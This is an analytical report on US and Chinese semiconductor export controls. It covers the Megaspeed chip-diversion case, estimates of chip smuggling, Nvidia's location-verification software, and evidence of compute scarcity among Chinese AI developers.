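American rules increasingly require suppliers to investigate their customers. In April 2026 China's State Council issued a regulation that lets officials act against anyone who investigates supply chains inside China in violation of Chinese law. Morrison Foerster advises companies to check several Chinese laws before giving a foreign authority information from China. A chip seller that investigates who owns a Shenzhen customer thoroughly enough to satisfy American rules could therefore break Chinese law if it gathers the information in the wrong way. The safest course is to rely on public records and on information that the customer knowingly provides for an American license application.

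A similar conflict exists over the chips themselves. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. American lawmakers had already proposed requiring chipmakers to add location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but later told investors that the Chinese government's questions had discouraged customers from buying. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor when it announced the summons, and Beijing also had an interest in steering buyers toward Chinese chips. But Beijing's concern about what Congress might require was reasonable.

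If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Nvidia can be open with Chinese buyers about any tracking it has to add, but it can't promise them chips without it. Beijing can still tell those buyers not to buy Nvidia's chips.

### Beijing's objections to the remote-access rule

China's government objected to the November 2026 rule the day after Washington announced it. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked for talks, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that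 the United States was applying its own law to business in other countries.

The complaint has some force. A Malaysian company renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer has no obvious connection with the United States beyond the chips' origin. Chen Hong, a professor at East China Normal University, told the Global Times that the exemption for eligible American companies shows that commercial interests also played a part. American officials could answer that they can supervise American companies more easily. China has also tried to control trade between other countries. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule a month later.

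By November 18, Beijing had not specified its countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. It could impose new limits on rare earth exports, since the truce covering those exports expires on January 10, 2027.

China had already retaliated in August against earlier American restrictions. It tightened reviews of drone exports to the United States and banned people and companies in China from dealing with seven American organizations that it accused of helping to enforce US measures. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that one was a testing company that had assisted the US communications regulator. China targeted others over sanctions related to Xinjiang, including the supply-chain software company Altana and the Responsible Business Alliance,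 an industry group that promotes labor and environmental standards.

Those measures matter to anyone who wants suppliers to judge customers by their conduct. An outside auditor who checks whether a Chinese customer uses chips for surveillance may see this as protecting human rights. The Chinese government may see it as helping the United States impose sanctions, and may ban the auditor from doing business in China.

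### What Chinese suppliers could offer abroad

A foreign developer that moves to a Chinese supplier to escape American rules will come under Chinese rules. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would restrict the deployment of controlled models overseas but let customers use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were meant partly to prevent misuse.

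Suppose a Brazilian hospital wants to use a controlled model from Alibaba. Under the draft, the hospital could send questions to Alibaba's servers in China, but Alibaba would need a license to install the model on a server in Brazil. If the model's parameters were already public, the hospital could download them and run the model itself.

These options differ in how much the hospital has to trust Alibaba and Beijing. Alibaba and Beijing could cut off online access in a day and might be able to see the hospital's questions, but they can't take back a downloaded model. An installed copy of a closed model, the option the draft restricts, would give the hospital much of the same security as a downloaded model. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

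Washington's November rule limits Chinese developers' remote use of American chips. Beijing's draft would let foreigners use Chinese models remotely but would control the transfer of the models themselves. An American developer that built a product on a closed Chinese model would be no more assured of neutral service than a Chinese developer renting Nvidia chips.

### The prosecutor's email account

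US sanctions tested Microsoft's promises of dependable service in 2025. In February, the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies could face penalties for providing services to him. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

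Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. This doesn't contradict the staff's main point, since the court remained a customer while its prosecutor lost his account. It is unclear whether Microsoft disconnected him itself or the court did so after discussing the sanctions with the company.

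Peter Ganten, who chaired a German association of open-source software companies, called the episode a wake-up call for anyone responsible for public computer systems. Microsoft told The New York Times that it had since changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. It also said that four of the court's judges kept their email accounts when the United States sanctioned them in June. The court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

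Microsoft's promise to go to court over orders to suspend its European cloud would not have protected Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court prosecutor, because US sanctions targeted him individually. A developer in a rival state is in much the same position, since a sanction or export rule can single it out while other customers keep their service.

### The Indian refinery

Two months later, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy because of European sanctions. Nayara runs a large oil refinery in western India and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and within days the company's employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's meeting software.

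Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for the services, that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to stop them, and that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of European sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about two days later, and Nayara dropped the case. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking with the EU about continuing service.

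Microsoft had some reason to be cautious, since EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries, including the Irish one through which it does much of its international business. But Microsoft found a way to resume service once Nayara went to court, which suggests it could have looked for one before cutting the company off. It could at least have warned Nayara and given it time to copy its email.

Nayara's experience shows that Europeans can disrupt an Indian company's access to Microsoft's services, as they fear Washington will do to them. Microsoft's European promises did not protect Nayara, but an Indian court, or at least the prospect of a ruling from one, did.

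### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

A supplier can keep serving a customer and still fail to protect the customer's data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities, with a valid legal order, demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored abroad. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened and that Microsoft resists requests without a proper legal basis.

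Carniaux's answer was more useful than a guarantee would have been, because a customer could plan around it. The French government could encrypt its stored files and keep the keys, so that Microsoft would have nothing readable to hand over. This is harder to do for AI, because chips normally have to work on unencrypted data. A developer training a model on a foreign cloud would need confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area of the chip, and would have to trust whoever designed that area.

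### What a supplier under two legal orders can promise

Some suppliers have dealt with the conflict by separating their businesses. In China, a local company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud, and other Chinese companies operate Amazon's. This lets the service follow Chinese data rules without putting the rest of the company under them. But the local operator still needs an American license for advanced chips.

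A single company that is subject to both American and Chinese law could make some promises to a Chinese developer and keep them:

| Promise | Could the supplier keep it? |
|---|---|
| To keep supplying advanced chips | Not if Washington refuses a license, though it could offer compensation |
| To stop only when a law requires it | Yes, and this would also lower the risk of a lawsuit in China |
| To hide no tracking or kill switch | Yes, unless a government compels it to act in secret |
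| To keep data from every government | No, unless it can't read the data |
| To give notice and time to move | Usually, but some orders take effect at once |

A supplier comes closest to neutrality by promising to stop service only when a law requires it, but most cloud contracts don't include that promise. AWS's standard terms let it drop a customer at a government's request. A more neutral contract would let the supplier interrupt service only under a binding order, require it to tell the customer which law applies when it legally can, and limit the interruption to what that law covers. Under such a contract, Nayara might have lost no service, and a Chinese developer renting 1,500 chips in Malaysia could keep the 757 that the American rule allows.

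A supplier given opposite orders would side with whichever government could stop it from delivering. For advanced chips that is usually the United States, since Washington can cut off the supply while a Chinese court can only make the supplier pay. A supplier should disclose this before a Chinese developer builds its business on those chips, so the developer can decide whether a lower price or a faster chip is worth the risk.

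## Can suppliers know who uses their chips?

A supplier can't refuse a customer it doesn't recognize. A chip designer often sells to a server maker, which sells to a data center, which rents the chips to someone else. To know who uses its chips, the designer has to find out who really owns the data center, whether the chips are still there, and who is renting them. All three were in doubt at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia.

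### How Megaspeed became a large customer

Megaspeed began in 2023, when a Chinese gaming and cloud company called 7Road split off its Singapore business. 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. According to *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025), which draws on trade records and visits to four countries, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion between June 2024 and June 2025. Most came from Aivres, a Californian server company that appears to be a subsidiary of China's Inspur. The US government had put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, but Aivres, as an American company, could still buy Nvidia's chips freely.

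The address on Speedmatrix's shipping records was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023 and $294 million in 2024, while its total assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press. The Times could not find out where the money for the chips came from.

These purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary. Nvidia's compliance staff reviewed its ownership and concluded that it had no Chinese shareholders. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under President Biden, told the Times that Megaspeed nonetheless raised "many red flags". But an odd address and sudden wealth don't prove that the company diverted chips. A Megaspeed manager said most of its clients were Chinese, and much of the industry then thought Chinese companies could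 legally rent chips located in Southeast Asia.

### What Nvidia's inspections found

In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Boxed equipment worries inspectors because a buyer may show it to them and then ship it elsewhere. Three people told the Times that American officials had raised their concerns with Nvidia, though the officials had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China. Jensen Huang has since testified that nobody raised red flags about Megaspeed with him. Both accounts can be true if his staff heard the warning and didn't pass it on.

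MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that gives the government's own chronology. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents and Singaporean authorities checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list that month.

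Four months later, an Nvidia spokesman told the Times that employees had just visited Megaspeed again and "found no evidence of diversion". He described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud operating within the rules. Nvidia also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no orders for months, but didn't explain why. Nvidia was vouching for a customer it had privately stopped supplying, perhaps only as a precaution, and readers of its statement had no way of knowing it had stopped.

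It is also unclear how well the ban worked. According to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative website RedState, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Trade records seen by the Times suggest that shipments had stopped by late July.

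In December 2025 Bloomberg published the most serious discrepancy. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, but Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. That left

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

processors for Megaspeed to account for. Some could have been in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia hadn't visited, so the gap was a reason to count again, not proof of smuggling.

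In the fall of 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's processors. A few days later Nvidia would not say whether it had made the new inspections it promised in December 2025, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could settle the question if investigators can compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records.

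### The investigations and the Entity List decision

Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang in the summer of 2025 and stopped her from leaving the country. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then called Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, to ask whether his agency was involved, people familiar with the call told Bloomberg (Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*). According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's lawyers also contacted the Commerce agents on the case, and the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

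Suppliers can only partly know who uses their chips. A chipmaker usually knows its direct buyer, but that buyer may resell the chips or rent out access to them. Cloud providers can see more because they keep control of the hardware and hold account, billing and usage records. Even so, a customer can hide its identity by signing up through a shell company or buying access from a reseller.

Hours after the reinstatement, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). This is a judgment about risk, not a finding that Megaspeed had smuggled anything. One of the seven is a unit of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips (NextShark's *U.S.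 blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*).

The United States blacklisted Megaspeed more than two years after the first American inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay but also asked, "Did Nvidia know their client", as quoted in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Months earlier, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia, Bridge Data Centres, had stopped housing it. By April 2026 the landlord, which belongs to the investment firm Bain Capital, had given Megaspeed's space to another cloud company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

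Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged the company. It has also subpoenaed Nvidia but doesn't regard it as a target, according to an unnamed person quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). On December 1, Jensen Huang told House members that some of Nvidia's chips had reached China, after years of saying there was no evidence of diversion. He maintains he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting any.

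### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. The researchers simulated two broad routes, one through small resellers and one through cloud companies acting as fronts, and varied the assumptions each time. The median result was about 140,000 chips.

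Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first added up alleged cases on the export side, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, the second gave about 700,000, and combining them gave 660,000.

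| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand (not stated as a 90% range) |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. Zakaria started from the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the think tank's method.

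Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose known cases account for 150,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China. If investigators and reporters detect 80% of smuggling, the true total is 150,000 ÷ 0.8 = 187,500. If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible.

Megaspeed's missing processors and a case involving the server maker Super Micro together account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing, but its estimate would be firmer if someone established where those processors are.

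Trade records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference of about $3 billion, although two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as how each records goods in transit.

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a much higher total of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware received by China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. If all of it were B200s drawing 1,000 watts each, that would be 1.5 million chips, or about 3.4 million H100 equivalents. There would be far fewer chips if the figure includes power for cooling and the rest of the server. SemiAnalysis doesn't explain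 its conversion, so its estimate deserves less weight than Epoch AI's.

Large-scale chip diversion has almost certainly taken place, but its extent is uncertain. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range is more than five times the bottom, and its median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI compute. Most of Nvidia's chips have gone where they were supposed to go, which matters for how suspicious a supplier should be of an ordinary customer.

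### Prosecutions and penalties

Prosecutors have mainly pursued resellers and individuals. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over server sales worth $390 million.

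In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, in the largest case so far, which is still an allegation. Prosecutors say that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating the $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. In October 2026, the department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, another server seller, over more than $300 million of servers.

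By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). It also claimed that penalties had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden years.

Large suppliers have paid penalties mostly for their own sales to forbidden customers. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was one example. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, and the chip-design software company Cadence agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Reuters reported in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over chips it made that ended up with Huawei.

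Smuggling can still be profitable enough to justify the risk, so a supplier can't assume that fear of prosecution will keep its customers honest. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally but $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases in 2024, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

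### How a location check works

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A visitor who only looks at racks can't tell whether they contain the right chips. An electronic check can identify each chip and estimate how far away it is.

The estimate relies on the limited speed of signals. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply:

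**Greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed**

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most

10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers

away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

The supplier learns much less from a slow answer. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometers away, a range that includes much of China, but a busy network could cause the same delay for a chip in Malaysia. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China but can't prove that one is inside. It also depends on the answer coming from the right chip, so each chip needs a secret key that other machines can't copy.

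Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software includes a version of this check. A data center operator installs a program on its servers, and the program sends each chip's location, temperature, power use and workload to an online dashboard that the operator can view. The program can't disable a chip, and Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that Nvidia says its processors contain no built-in tracking device. That is consistent with Nvidia's public opposition to hidden controls.

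Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, was originally voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defense against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use it if they wanted to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

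Later that month the company extended the requirement to all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised physical inspections after delivery and said the software would help verify chips during government inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing.

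Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 processors. Even 100,000 B300s would be only about 250,000 H100 equivalents, less than a tenth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. A chip that is switched off or still in its box reports nothing, so the software would not have helped explain the boxes in Malaysia.

A chip's location also does not identify its user. A processor in Johor can pass every location check while an engineer in Hangzhou trains a model on it. The data center's operator knows who pays to rent the chip, but Nvidia knows only if the operator tells it.

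### The 51% request

Nvidia has reportedly tried to deal with remote users by limiting how much business its customers do with China. According to the Financial Times, its sales staff began telling cloud companies in the summer of 2026 that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China. TechRadar reports that the condition applies worldwide but only to future contracts, and that Nvidia delivered it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when asked about it (Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*).

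Other reports describe the limit as a share of services or computing capacity, which can change whether a company complies. Suppose a cloud company rents 40% of its chips to Chinese customers, who pay twice as much per chip as other customers because they have fewer alternatives. The Chinese customers would provide 80 of every 140 dollars of revenue, or 57%. The company would be within the limit if it were measured by capacity, but over it if it were measured by revenue.

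The percentage of chips rented to Chinese customers is also a poor measure of danger. Under Nvidia's condition, a company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer, enough for a very large training run, but a company with 1,000 could not rent 510 to a Chinese translation service. The government's November rule deals with this by limiting the total computing power available to Chinese companies. Nvidia's condition still encourages cloud companies to find other customers, which makes them less likely to be fronts for a single Chinese buyer.

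Some of the burden falls on companies that have done nothing wrong. A Singaporean provider said it was hard to find enough customers elsewhere and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". If Nvidia gave the condition only verbally, a cloud company has no text to show its customers or to challenge. Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its chips by more than half in 2026. It hasn't said how many of the dropped companies had failed a check and how many merely looked risky.

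### What checks cost honest customers

Even an accurate check will accuse many innocent companies if diversion is rare. Suppose that 20 of a supplier's 1,000 customers are diverting chips. A check catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 16 diverters and 49 honest customers, so only about a quarter of the flagged companies would be guilty:

16 ÷ (16 + 49) ≈ 25%.

A supplier that refused everyone it flagged would lose three honest customers for every diverter it stopped. It would do better to ask questions about flagged customers and delay further shipments to them until it has answers.

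Monitoring also reveals customers' business. The workload and power readings that help an operator find a faulty processor could show a competitor when a developer is training a large model. Nvidia has invested in AI developers, so those developers' competitors have reason to care what Nvidia can see. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, warns that badly designed security requirements for chips could erode the trust that American suppliers' dominance depends on.

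Suppliers can intrude less on their customers by collecting less data. To detect diversion, Nvidia needs to know which country a chip is in, but not how heavily it is used. To check remote users, it needs confirmation that a data center has screened its renters, which an independent auditor could provide without disclosing their names. Customers should know what the supplier collects and who receives it, and should have a chance to explain a suspicious result.

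But privacy can't justify knowing almost nothing about where billions of dollars of chips have gone. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs better information on who uses cloud computing to judge whether its controls work, and recommends know-your-customer rules.

### How much care is reasonable

Nvidia says it follows the law as written and that officials should identify suspicious companies. The law requires somewhat more, since a seller aware of a high probability of diversion counts as knowing about it. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren quotes official guidance that deliberately avoiding bad news can make the penalty worse.

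Huang is right that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A supplier can't read intelligence reports, and a determined buyer may deceive even a careful inspector. So it is fairer to judge a supplier, given what it could have found out, by the checks it made than by whether a chip later turned up in China.

Larger orders should also get more thorough checks. For a few servers, a supplier can confirm the buyer's identity and owners from public records and compare the names with the Entity List. For $2 billion of chips, the supplier should also find out where the money comes from and who will use the chips, and count them by serial number on delivery and again some months later. If these extra checks cost $10 million, they would add half a percent to the price of the order.

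By that standard, Nvidia should have done more before Megaspeed's largest purchases. Reporters found the storefront address and the connection to 7Road by checking records and visiting buildings, which Nvidia could have done too. Given these signs, Nvidia should have sought a full count and paused sales until it had one, though it didn't have to treat Megaspeed as a smuggler. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about nine months after American officials reportedly first told it of their concerns.

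The people who make these decisions also need enough independence to stop a sale. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, and that Teter told lawmakers it wasn't really him (Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*). Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position and a board committee on export controls. The new officer will be more useful if they can warn the board about a customer without needing Huang's approval, especially when Huang knows the customer personally.

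## Do restrictions slow rival developers?

Withholding chips slows a developer only if it is short of computing power, can't make up the shortage elsewhere, and needs computing power more than it needs new ideas or data. There is good evidence that advanced chips are scarce in China and that developers there struggle to find substitutes. It is less clear that the shortage has held back their best models by more than a few months.

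### How much compute China has

Epoch AI traces AI chips through customs records and production data. By its count, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But Epoch counts chips by location, not by user, so processors that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share.

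In ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. His count includes chips they had bought legally, smuggled, made domestically or rented abroad. Legal purchases, the best-documented part, come to only about 460,000.

His colleague Nick Corvino started from the work that the chips do. He estimated how many H100s it would take to run China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services, added a smaller number for training, and got about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment:

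558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The two men compared results only after they had finished, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk puts the plausible share of chips in use at 10% to 30%, which would give totals of 5.6 million and 1.9 million respectively. The assumption also implies that four in five Chinese chips are idle, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage unless many of them are old, poorly connected or held by organizations that don't need them.

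Converting every chip to H100s may also understate China's capacity to run finished models. China bought roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's weaker H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s because the conversion is based on arithmetic speed. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100, his total for running models would be about 4 million.

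According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's compute higher, at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, including 1 million in foreign clouds. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. It also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that lists of verified Chinese systems give only a lower bound, because so little information about them is public.

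Jensen Huang argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute to build leading models, because it makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips and could simply connect more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds that such a figure would include the chips in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training models. China makes closer to a million AI chips a year.

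In all these estimates, China has much less compute than the United States, but the ratio is uncertain by a factor of two or more. None of them shows why China has less.

### What chips cost in China

Prices are better evidence of scarcity, because they reflect what buyers will pay for a chip. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026) collected quotes from Chinese traders for a server with eight H200s. The price rose from a low of 2.1–2.2 million yuan in late 2025 to about 5.75 million in mid-September 2026, when traders reported that chips sold out within hours. By late October one quote was roughly three times its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026), but that was an asking price, which buyers may not have paid. A university's procurement result that month listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about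 3.5 million for eight, though a complete server also includes other parts.

Comparing prices in China and the United States helps to separate the effect of trade barriers from that of worldwide demand for chips. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, the price of an eight-chip B300 server rose 10% in the United States, from about $500,000 to $550,000, and 75% in China, from about 4 million yuan to 7 million ($1 million). If traders could move servers freely, they would buy them in the United States and sell them in China until the prices nearly met. Growing Chinese demand alone would then raise both prices, so the difference between them suggests that something is blocking trade. By October the Chinese price was more than four times the price abroad.

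Washington forbids the sale of B300s to China, and industry sources linked the earlier price rise to the crackdown on smuggling that followed the Super Micro charges. American restrictions therefore probably explain most of the difference for that chip. The H200 is a less clear case because Beijing has also kept it out. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the H200s each Chinese company may buy under its American license must stay outside the mainland. If a Chinese developer can't get H200s, the reason may be Chinese restrictions rather than American ones.

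Rents give some idea of how well Chinese chips can replace American ones. In September 2026, a server with Nvidia's H100 rented for 87,000 yuan a month in eastern China on a one-year contract, and one with Huawei's 910C rented for 66,000, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. Renters were accepting other models that offered the same computing power. People who pay three quarters of the H100 price for the Huawei server evidently find it useful. But developers would have little reason to pay so much for Nvidia's if Huawei's were also plentiful.

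### What the developers say

Chinese developers have complained for years about limited access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money had never been. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said that American developers could devote huge amounts of compute to research on their next models, while his own team was short of compute and used most of its chips to serve customers.

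In July 2026, Moonshot, a Beijing developer with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, then the strongest model with downloadable parameters. Within days it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Turning away paying customers is better evidence of a shortage than a complaint, but a popular product can cause a shortage at any company, and announcing one advertises the product's popularity.

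The shortage may soon affect training too. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. The same person said that capacity available in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Moonshot has since looked for chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether their processors could be used for training.

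These people have reasons not to be fully candid. A company gains by sounding desperate if it wants its government to approve imports or Washington to relax its rules, and by sounding confident if it needs investors. Moonshot has told investors it plans to go public. The forecast that its next model could be six months late is more believable because it wouldn't help the company sell shares, but it is still one insider's prediction.

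### How far behind the models are

If compute limits what a developer can achieve, Chinese models should trail American ones. Most measurements compare open models with closed ones, but because the best open models are Chinese, the comparison gives a fair estimate of the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of several tests to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because this method adds a day to the gap every day until somebody releases a better open model.

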